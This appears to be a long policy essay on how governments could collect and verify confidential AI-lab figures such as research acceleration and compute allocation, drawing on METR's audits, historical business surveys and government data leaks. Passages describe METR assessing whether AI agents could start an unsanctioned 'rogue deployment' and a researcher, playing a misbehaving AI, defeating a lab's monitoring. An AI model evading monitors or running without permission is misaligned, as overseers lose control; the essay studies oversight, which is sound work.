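FOIA wouldn't normally reach a spreadsheet that never left the lab, although it could reach an official's notes about it. The bigger weakness of a clean room is that people can remember what they read there. It can keep a thousand pages of training logs from leaking, but anyone who has seen a two-digit acceleration multiplier can repeat it elsewhere.

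Officials visiting the lab would also see only what the lab showed them. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. A government could write that rule into law, so that withholding data without a good reason would hurt a lab as much as a bad figure would.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Competing labs have already answered questions from the same outside body in confidence. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains how the assessment was done.

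Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report, which ran to over 300 pages according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy.

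METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. The companies had supplied information on the pace of progress, but the report's executive summary gives no acceleration multiplier.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they had considerable power over its contents:

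- A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not say that it had left.
- It could redact or anonymise anything unpublished about itself. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

Letting labs leave silently would make a survey of acceleration seriously misleading. If five labs averaged 2.2 and the one reporting 5 left, the average would drop to 1.5, and readers wouldn't know why.

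METR acknowledges that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its work. It tried not to invite comparisons between them, rarely fought redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A government agency with legal powers could avoid much of this, but it might also get less candid answers, for the reasons that made the FTC want census returns.

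A written answer can leave out important facts about a lab's monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. A lab could have truthfully reported that it monitored its agents without officials learning how easily the monitoring could be defeated or how much access to the notes would have helped.

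METR intended the exercise to be repeatable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the aim as assessing each company regularly and combining the assessments into public reports on the whole industry, which would help governments track risk. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### Who holds the evaluator to account?

Access terms vary widely, even when the same evaluator works with the same company. METR (2025) compared the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks with the public version and found the redactions justified on balance. An agency could cheaply copy this method by having an auditor check whether the public part of a filing fairly represents the secret part.

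Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under tighter terms: they saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. By the time the review came out in October, Anthropic had announced better terms for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions, as it did in METR's November assessment.

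Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that this arrangement exists because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Those are also the figures a collecting agency would most want. Cotra's objection to relying on an evaluator's private judgment is strong here because an evaluator certifying a research acceleration multiplier has no standard rules to follow, unlike an accountant certifying a company's revenue.

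An evaluator that works with several labs also becomes a target for theft. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff also learn that they can reveal which model METR has by telling someone that it has no access to a different one, or by betting on a public prediction market.

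Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026 that it called near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026). In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A small non-profit holding every major lab's compute plans would need much stronger defences than most organisations of its size, though these incidents aren't evidence that a government would do better.

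### How much would an audit prove?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for safety and security audits. The scale is also useful for auditing research acceleration, because the levels differ in how much the auditor must rely on the company's word.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Examples of access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Models, written statements, some interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
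| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Records of compute allocation, samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

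The cost estimates are very uncertain. METR's four-company pilot looks closest to AAL-1, since it was short and relied heavily on the companies' own statements. To check the distribution of compute, a government would need at least AAL-2, the first level that includes the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

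At $1 million each, auditing five labs would cost a trivial amount by the industry's standards. Qualified auditors are harder to find, especially ones with no shares in the companies. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea.)

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What can the government verify? | What could it lose? | Who must be trusted? |
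|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filing | Whatever its legal powers let it check | Every lab's answers | The agency, now and in future |
| Secure data centre | The same | Every lab's answers | The agency and its approved users |
| Secure multiparty computation | That the sum is correct for the numbers entered | Only the aggregate | The labs to enter true figures, and enough participants not to collude |
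| Officials at the lab | The records they see | Their notes and memories | The labs to show complete records, and the officials |
| Outside evaluator | Little beyond the evaluator's reasoning | Whatever the evaluator reports | The evaluator's judgment, independence and security |

Combining these methods could cover some of the gaps. The labs could calculate their average multiplier jointly, and each could give an evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the number it had entered. Each lab would have to mix its number with a long random code first, or the evaluator could work out the number by trying every multiplier from 1.0 to 9.9. The evaluator would then visit a lab chosen at random, recalculate its multiplier from the original records, and check that the fingerprint matched. The government would receive the average and be told whether the lab had passed.

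The government would still not know which lab was at 5. The evaluator might know after a visit, so the law would have to specify whether the evaluator must tell anyone.

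## Do companies answer such surveys fully, and how are false answers caught?

Large companies usually answer a compulsory survey in the end, but they can delay answering for years by going to court, and the agency may then struggle to tell whether the answers are right. Statisticians can tolerate some missing and mistaken answers when they survey tens of thousands of companies, but not when they survey five AI labs, because one false figure could change the average a good deal without anyone noticing.

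### The price of not answering

The closest existing survey is the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks tens of thousands of companies each year what they spend on research. The survey is compulsory, and census law sets a $500 fine for refusing to answer and a fine of up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer. When a company doesn't reply, statisticians can estimate its answers from its earlier filings or from similar companies. That is reasonable for a machine-tool maker but would hardly work for a frontier lab, because the only similar companies are the few other labs in the survey, and last year's filing is a poor basis for estimating the answers of a lab whose research has just doubled in pace.

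The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis runs compulsory surveys of investment into and out of the United States. The statute sets a civil penalty of $2,500 to $25,000, before adjustments for inflation, for failing to report, and wilful refusal can bring a year in prison. The fine would be too small to deter an AI lab, though the risk of prison might worry its executives.

Form PF is closer in purpose to a lab filing. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file it in confidence with the Securities and Exchange Commission so that regulators can watch for risks to the financial system. In June 2018 the commission fined 13 advisers $75,000 each for failing to file over several years. The fines came years late, even though a missing form is the easiest violation to detect. The agency only has to compare the forms it received with a list of the advisers who owed one.

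### The Line of Business programme

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faced much stronger resistance in the 1970s. Many large American companies had merged into conglomerates during the 1960s, and outsiders could no longer tell from their accounts which products made money. The FTC began designing a survey in 1970 to collect this information and tried it on a limited scale with figures for 1973. In August 1975 it ordered 450 of the largest manufacturers to report for 1974.

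The form required each company to name its subsidiaries, list its lines of business, and give revenues, costs, profits and assets for each line, according to *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld these orders. Each company also had to reconcile these figures with its published accounts. All companies had to use the same product categories so that the FTC could add up the answers for an industry.

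The FTC promised to keep companies' answers confidential and wrote its confidentiality rules into the resolution that launched the survey, according to *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (1975), a federal court ruling in New York. But the FTC also intended to use the industry totals to choose targets for antitrust investigations. Even a company that trusted the promise could therefore expect its answers to bring investigators to its industry.

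Of the 450 companies, 180 asked the FTC to cancel its orders. The FTC refused, and went to court against those that still wouldn't comply. These companies argued that the FTC had no authority to collect the data, that its secrecy rules were too weak, that compliance cost too much and that the results would be unreliable. A law review note from the period, *The FTC's Annual Line-of-Business Reporting Program*, describes the wider debate as weighing the need for the information against the burden on companies.

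The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the FTC in 1978. It held that ordering a company to file a report is an investigative act, so the FTC didn't have to follow the formal process for making a rule. That process can take years, and the rule on cyberattack reports is still unfinished. An agency with the FTC's kind of power could send AI labs a questionnaire much sooner.

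The D.C. Circuit also ruled on a companion survey, which asked 1,100 companies for the value of the products they had shipped in 1972. The Census Bureau had already asked them nearly the same question. The companies argued that the 1962 law protecting their copies of census reports also protected them from having to answer it again. The court held that the law protected only the copies. A regulator could therefore ask a lab for a figure it had already given to census statisticians, provided the regulator didn't demand the lab's copy of the census form.

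The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, which left the companies no choice but to comply, according to *Analysis of the FTC Line of Business and Corporate Patterns Reports Litigation* (1979). By then the lawsuits had already set the programme back considerably. In April 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, told the FTC that it had published no reports and achieved none of the programme's objectives (GAO, 1979). About 40% of the companies had not yet supplied any data, the equivalent of two labs in a survey of five.

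The FTC had spent about $1.2 million in five years, and it estimated that four annual forms could cost the companies more than $37 million. It put the average at $24,000 and 960 hours of work per form. Five of the companies that sued estimated their costs at $150,000 to $3 million. The trial court found the highest estimate unsubstantiated and thought the others were overstated, mainly because the companies had assumed they needed better data than the form required. Cost would be a weaker objection for AI labs, which already track their compute closely.

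The dispute about reliability was more serious. Companies said their figures couldn't be compared because they used different accounting methods. The FTC replied that it could correct for some of the differences statistically and that others would cancel out. GAO couldn't tell who was right, because the secrecy rules kept it and everyone else outside the FTC from examining the data. A law on AI reporting could avoid this problem by giving a named auditor access to the filings from the start.

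The FTC published the 1974 results in 1981 and the 1977 results in 1985. By then the commission had new leaders who doubted that the survey was worth its cost, and it never collected figures for a fifth year. Delays that long would be a bigger problem for data on AI than they were for data on manufacturers' profits. In December 2026, even figures only four years old would date from the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

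The data did prove useful to economists. Earlier studies had found that companies in concentrated industries earned higher profits, and the link was much less robust in the Line of Business figures. But even this use led four of America's largest manufacturers to sue, as Judge Sofaer describes in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. They wanted to stop the FTC from showing their reports to research consultants who were not its full-time employees. An agency that expects to need outside AI specialists would do well to settle their access to the reports before the first filing.

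### Secrecy claims that nobody checks

Chemical companies caused the opposite problem. They filed their reports, then claimed that almost all of them contained secrets.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of these notices included information that companies claimed was confidential. The EPA didn't have the staff to check most of these claims. It challenged only about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The EPA picked claims it already doubted, so they aren't a fair sample, but the withdrawals suggest that many companies were claiming secrecy out of habit.

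Since Congress changed the rules in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. The EPA must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Protection usually lapses after 10 years unless the company justifies it again, and the earliest claims under the new law reached that limit in June 2026.

The EPA also made companies renew their old claims to keep a chemical's identity secret. When it published the results in February 2019, more than 80% of the roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use had public identities. Some of those identities had always been public, so the figure doesn't show how much the reform achieved.

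AI labs have the same reason to mark everything confidential, since doing so has no downside for them and leaving something sensitive unmarked could help a rival. A collecting agency could protect compute plans and efficiency figures automatically and require a reason for keeping anything else secret. It would also need enough staff to read the reasons. Ten years of confidentiality is far too long for most AI data, and a default of two or three years would be more sensible.

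### Why a lab might shade its figures

A lab has reason to understate its acceleration multiplier to a regulator that might restrict it, and to overstate it to investors, customers and potential hires, who may take fast research as a sign that the lab is winning. A lab that wants the whole industry to slow down also has reason to emphasise acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern.

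Confidential filing removes much of the temptation to overstate, because there is no audience to impress, but not the temptation to understate.

A lab can do either without inventing a number. Suppose its capability score is rising by 15 points a year. The multiplier is about 1.9 if the lab compares this with an earlier period when the score rose by 8 points a year, and 1.5 if it uses a period when the score rose by 10. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, and Brinsa notes, citing METR's assessment, that this could make the later increase look larger than it is. A lab that chose its own baseline could report any multiplier within quite a wide range and defend it in good faith.

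### The trouble with staff surveys

Asking a lab's researchers how much AI helps them seems like a way to avoid relying on the company's official account. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low.

METR's May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a small survey where almost everyone says no, a single yes could be the most important result.

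METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate the work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It recommended a larger sample, finer answer options, different framing, and other measures that might give earlier warning.

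People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by about 20%. AI has improved a lot since then, and Anthropic's staff know the tools much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about labs today. But the gap between the programmers' estimates and their real speed is still a good reason to distrust such estimates.

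Even an accurate answer may be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this could mean several different things:

| Meaning | What the survey would ask |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | Without AI, how many times faster would everyone have to work for the company to do equally well? |
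| More staff | Without AI, how many times more people of similar skill would the company need? |
| Speed on current tasks | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work | What fraction of the work does AI do? |

Having ten times as many staff is worth much less than having staff who work ten times as fast, because the extra people have to coordinate and some jobs can't be split. Last week's tasks are also misleading, because staff now do many small jobs they wouldn't have bothered with before.

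Redwood Research estimates what a true fourfold gain in the speed of staff would do to overall progress. It assumes that research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute for experiments to the power 0.45. It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, with the rest coming from larger training runs. If compute doesn't change, the multiplier is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times 4^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

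Redwood Research considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those would give multipliers from about 1.3 to 2.1, so the same survey answer could mean a modest acceleration or one that crosses Anthropic's threshold. Redwood Research also doubted the survey answer of 4. It guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55, which by the same formula makes overall progress 18% faster.

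Anthropic and its critic, Redwood Research, also disagreed about how far away the threshold was. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly 10 times larger than the one it observed, while Redwood Research thought a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough.

Redwood Research wants labs to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and would prefer a third party to run the same survey at every lab. It cares less about an unbiased sample than about asking people who fully understand the definitions. METR advises using a larger sample, which somewhat conflicts with that priority. An agency could do both by asking a large random sample one carefully worded question and interviewing a smaller group in depth, but basing a penalty on either would still be a mistake.

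### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report showed how an accurate statement can still give readers the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR also read, Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

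METR reviewed the section using the private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. Brinsa reports that METR calculated one leading indicator in the private version to be 1.97, and METR thought it more informative to call this "about 2" than "below 2". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because 2 was Anthropic's threshold. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below it. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

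A government form would have the same flaw if officials used it to ask only whether a lab's multiplier was above 2. Anthropic could honestly have answered no in August. Officials should instead ask for the lab's best estimate, a range, and the probability that the true figure is above each threshold. A lab that wrote "1.95, with a range of 1.4 to 2.6, and a 45% chance of exceeding 2" would have told them what they needed to know. Over several quarters, an auditor could also check whether a lab's central estimates were repeatedly just below a threshold.

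Labs can also change the thresholds they report against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for such a change, but an agency that wanted data it could compare over time would have to set its own definition and keep it.

### Definitions, cross-checks and signatures

Shared definitions are the easiest protection against misleading answers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws that rely on those counts. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, intended to make gaming harder and reporting consistent without discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety tests counted towards a compute limit, for example,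 a lab could get under the limit by running fewer of them.

An agency can then check whether a lab's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a lab's training compute and software efficiency both used to double every year. If progress is the product of the two, as in Cotra's calculation, the lab used to make two doublings of progress a year. If its efficiency now quadruples every year while its compute still doubles, it makes three doublings a year, which is a multiplier of 1.5. If the lab reports 1.2, either one of its figures is wrong or it has used a different definition, and the agency can ask which.

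The lab could also falsify its efficiency figure. To support a multiplier of 1.2, it would have to report efficiency growth of about 2.6-fold instead of fourfold, which would contradict its training records. The lab would have another record to alter for each additional metric.

Some of these records are held outside the lab, so an auditor can compare the compute a lab reports with invoices from cloud companies and chip suppliers, and with electricity bills. Reported headcount should match payroll taxes, and research spending should match the lab's audited accounts. The Line of Business form also required companies to reconcile their answers with their published figures. No outside record of the multiplier exists, so an agency can only check the figures used to calculate it.

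An executive who had to certify the filing personally would be at greater risk if an answer were false, and would probably ask more questions before submitting it. It is already a federal crime to knowingly lie to a government agency about something material, punishable by up to five years in prison. California's SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the ban might not cover claims about the pace of research.

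Audits determine whether anyone takes the signature seriously. Suppose an agency audits one of five labs every quarter, chosen at random. A lab that misreports all year has a 59% chance of at least one audit, while a lab that misreports for one quarter has a 20% chance. At 20%, even if the auditor always caught the lie, a maximum fine of $1 million would have an expected cost of $200,000, which is little to pay to avoid restrictions. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would raise the expected cost to €60 million.

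An auditor wouldn't always catch a false answer. METR had more access than most auditors would get, and it still would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true multiplier had been 1.3 or 3. If a lab reported 1.5 when the auditor's best guess was 2, nobody could prove that the lab was lying. The law should therefore penalize labs for misreporting facts such as compute records, benchmark scores and the dates on which staff got access to each model, and for not using the prescribed formula.

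### Logging every chip

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much more thorough check on compute. Each lab would keep a database of all the work its chips do and regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. The purpose is to let labs prove they are slowing down. Dean and Larsen want labs to shift compute away from making models more capable, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap on that work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But the database would also be useful to a government that only wanted accurate figures.

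Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours, along with details that depend on the work:

| Work | What else the lab would log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and data, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account key, the model, the amount of text and whether it feeds into training |
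| Internal use of models | The account key, the model and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The model and the work it was checking |

The lab would also keep transcripts of conversations with its models, except where it had agreed not to retain a customer's data.

The lab would then count its different chips in a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort its jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. Idle chips would get their own category. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to customers, 7% sits idle and the rest goes to smaller uses.

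The lab would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were really going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the project as capabilities work, which may be hard if the lab has written the description carefully.

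Dean and Larsen say that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If the 6% is a share of all the lab's compute, a lab that reported using 64% for capabilities might really be using 70%, which matters little. But under a 15% cap, a lab could be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

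Dean and Larsen also admit that there are several ways around the system. A lab could do the work on outside compute that its database doesn't cover, or misclassify capabilities research as something else. Executives could lie, and staff could conspire without their leaders knowing. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassification, partly because a lab under pressure could drift into them without anyone explicitly deciding to deceive. They recommend that every disclosure state that the company is doing neither.

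Dean and Larsen propose to deter executives from lying by making them legally liable for false disclosures. A lab would first make the disclosures as part of its safety framework under SB 53, and later in its financial reports or under a law with stronger penalties. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who could be held liable would order a good deal of checking inside the company.

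In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers unmonitored compute the basic loophole in almost any limit on AI research. If a rule banned internal use of a new model, a lab could comply on every chip the auditor knew about and break the rule on the others. Lifland therefore wants outside auditors to verify compute first, ideally with government support, whatever limits come later. The proposal is still at an early stage, and in the version on their blog, Larsen and Dean say they published it relatively quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

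A government could use the method without publishing the results. An agency might receive the full breakdown in confidence and disclose only whether the auditor approved it.

Auditors could also use the logs to measure automation without relying on anyone's opinion. Each research job would record which agent had started it, so an auditor could calculate the share of research compute used by jobs that AI agents, rather than people, started directly. If that share rose from 20% to 80% in a year, the lab would struggle to argue that AI's role hadn't changed. It could still dispute the multiplier, since agents can launch many experiments that teach the lab very little.

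## How have confidential business data leaked from governments?

A lab that reports honestly still has to trust the agency to keep its answers safe. Since 2011, a senator has published confidential data held by American agencies, a contractor has given such data to journalists, hackers have traded on it, and an intruder has broken into a system that held it. Some of the fixes that followed make large files harder to copy, but they would do little to protect a filing of five or six numbers.

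### A senator publishes oil traders' positions

In 2008, when oil reached a record $147 a barrel, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, collected data on oil positions from the dealers who arrange private trades. It wanted to understand trading both on and off the exchanges. The files named the traders and showed how much each had bet on prices rising or falling.

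The law forbids the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to release data on individual traders' positions, but requires it to give them to a congressional committee that requests them within its authority. *U.S. oil speculative data released by Senator, sparking ire* (Lynch, 2011) reports that the House Energy Committee requested the data and that the files then somehow reached Senator Bernie Sanders. His staff gave them to a Wall Street Journal reporter. *Commodity trading data leak relights speculation debate* (McCallion) reports that on 19 August 2011 Sanders posted the names and total positions of more than 200 traders on his website. The positions dated from December 2007 to June 2008.

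The traders said the release endangered their businesses. Sanders' office replied that three-year-old data no longer needed to be secret, according to Mother Jones' *$4 Gas*. That seems mostly right for a trader's holdings, which change quickly, though a rival could still learn something about a firm's usual strategy.

The CFTC found out only when Sanders' staff emailed it the data and asked to discuss them with its chief economist. It looked for a leaker among its employees and concluded that none of them had leaked the data. Lynch reports that nothing prevented lawmakers from publishing data once Congress had them, so there was no obvious person to punish. CBS News' *Regulators Try to Cover for Banks Again* reports that one commissioner called for better security and two former commissioners called for an investigation. Better security at the CFTC wouldn't have helped, because the agency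 had sent the files out lawfully.

Sanders argued that Americans had a right to know who had caused the price rise. A legislator who learned that one lab had reported an acceleration multiplier of 5 could make the same argument, and it would probably be stronger because the danger would be current.

### A contractor copies tax returns

Charles Littlejohn took a consulting job at the IRS in 2017 to steal Donald Trump's tax returns, according to an appeals court opinion quoted in *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info* (Stoll, 2026). The Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* explains that he ran deliberately broad searches on an IRS database to hide whom he was looking for, and evaded the agency's checks for large downloads and uploads by sending the files to a private website. He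 then saved them on personal devices, including an iPod.

Littlejohn gave Trump's records to The New York Times in 2019. In 2020 he stole the records of thousands of the richest Americans and gave them to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, which published nearly 50 articles based on them.

The court put the number affected by the second theft at about 7,600 people and 600 entities, but the count kept growing. By May 2024, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had identified 8,418 individuals and 70,343 businesses, and by November the IRS total was about 406,000 taxpayers, according to TIGTA's *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025). About 89% were businesses, the IRS told Congress in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax returns also spilled info*. The total probably grew because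 a rich person's tax records also contain information about partnerships and their other owners. A filing with a lab's multiplier and capital share would expose far fewer outsiders, although a detailed compute breakdown could reveal information about a cloud supplier's business.

The court found that victims had lost business and that their families had received physical threats. The IRS (2024) said it had seen no sign of identity theft. It also said the criminal case had kept it from seeing the full list of victims until February 2024, more than four years after Littlejohn's first disclosure. About 12,200 of its warning letters then came back undelivered. A lab would need to hear much sooner to change a leaked training plan before a rival could exploit it.

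Littlejohn pleaded guilty and received five years in prison, the maximum for the charge, and a $5,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the sentence in July 2026 (Tillman, 2026, *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*). CIPSEA has the same maximum prison term. The threat of five years in prison didn't stop Littlejohn, but nobody can know how many others it has deterred.

Littlejohn worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. In January 2026 the Treasury Department cancelled its 31 contracts with the firm, saying it had failed to protect taxpayers' data. Booz Allen told FedScoop it was surprised, since it had helped the investigation that led to his prosecution. The IRS says it has narrowed access to its most sensitive data, increased monitoring, improved its access logs, and tightened its rules on email, printers and removable storage.

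Tax law also lets victims of leaks sue the government for damages, a right that labs might want. President Trump sued over the leak himself, and CBS News' *Judge rebukes Trump and DOJ over IRS lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge found he had filed the suit for an "improper purpose". In September an appeals court declined to block sanctions against Trump, two of his lawyers and others (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*).

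### Hackers trade on draft earnings reports

Public companies file their financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. They can submit a test file first to check that the system will accept the real one. The test file doesn't need real numbers, but some companies included their unpublished earnings.

The SEC (2019) alleged that in 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls and passed test files to traders. They traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement.

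The Justice Department's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* gives the timing of one theft on 19 May 2016:

| Time | What prosecutors say happened |
|---|---|
| 3:32 p.m. | A company uploaded a test file |
| 3:38 p.m. | The hackers copied it to a server in Lithuania |
| 3:42 to 3:59 p.m. | A trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares |
| 4:02 p.m. | The company announced that it expected record earnings |

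The trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000, a return of about 11%. The people who had sold to the trader missed that gain.

The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017, a year or more after most of the thefts. GAO found that 26 of its security recommendations to the SEC were still unresolved at the end of September 2016. Those recommendations concerned the SEC's financial and general support systems, so they don't show how the hackers got into EDGAR.

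The SEC charged nine defendants in January 2019, and prosecutors charged Ieremenko and another man with crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020) announced the SEC's settlements with two of the traders and a company that one of them controlled.

In February 2019, the SEC delayed its collection of confidential data from investment funds to reduce its "cyber risk profile", a change directly relevant to AI reporting. It had planned to collect monthly reports of what the funds owned within 30 days of the end of each month. Instead, it decided to collect each quarter's reports together, up to 60 days after the quarter ended. For a quarter ending in March, a fund could now file its January holdings at the end of May rather than at the start of March. The January data would be four months old by then, so a thief who broke into the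 SEC would find less worth trading on.

This protection has proved easy to reverse. In 2024 the SEC readopted a 30-day monthly deadline, but it paused the change in April 2025. It proposed a 45-day deadline in February 2026, according to Sidley's *Investment Funds Update* (2026). An agency collecting AI figures would also have to choose between getting data sooner and keeping it safer.

### An intruder reaches chemical plants' security files

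CISA, the agency due to receive cyberattack reports under CIRCIA, ran an online system for chemical plants that terrorists might target. Plants used it to report their chemicals, weak points and security plans. They also submitted details of people who wanted access to sensitive areas, so the government could check those people for links to terrorism.

On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. CISA says it quickly complied. Four days after the order, an intruder began exploiting an Ivanti device connected to the chemical system. CISA (2024) found that the intruder installed a program for running commands remotely and used it several times over two days. A second CISA system was also compromised.

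In April, CISA's parent department told Congress that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the "antiquated" system gave investigators so little visibility. But in June, CISA told people whose data it had held that its investigation had found no evidence of theft. Grassley (2025) published the April notice with a letter asking for the full findings. The data were encrypted, and although copies of the keys were stored in the same system, CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder.

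The system held personal data on 506,191 people. Every record had a name and date of birth, but fewer than 1% had details such as a passport number. The department rated the risk to these people as moderate and knew of no misuse. It also said much of the information about the plants might already be public.

Nobody had identified the intruder by April 2024, though the methods resembled those of state-sponsored hackers. CISA took the system offline when it discovered the breach. CISA had stopped collecting the vetting data in July 2023 but still held it six months later. Deleting it promptly would have protected half a million people even if the software was vulnerable.

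### Which safeguards would protect a few numbers?

A big security advantage of filing only a few numbers is that an agency can easily keep them offline. If five labs each reported six figures every quarter, the agency would receive 120 figures a year, which would fit on a single sheet of paper. It could keep them in a safe or on a computer with no network connection, where the hackers who got into EDGAR and the chemical system couldn't have reached them. The labs would need to deliver the figures by hand or through a system that deleted its copy once they arrived. An agency couldn't do this so easily with logs of every job on a lab's chips.

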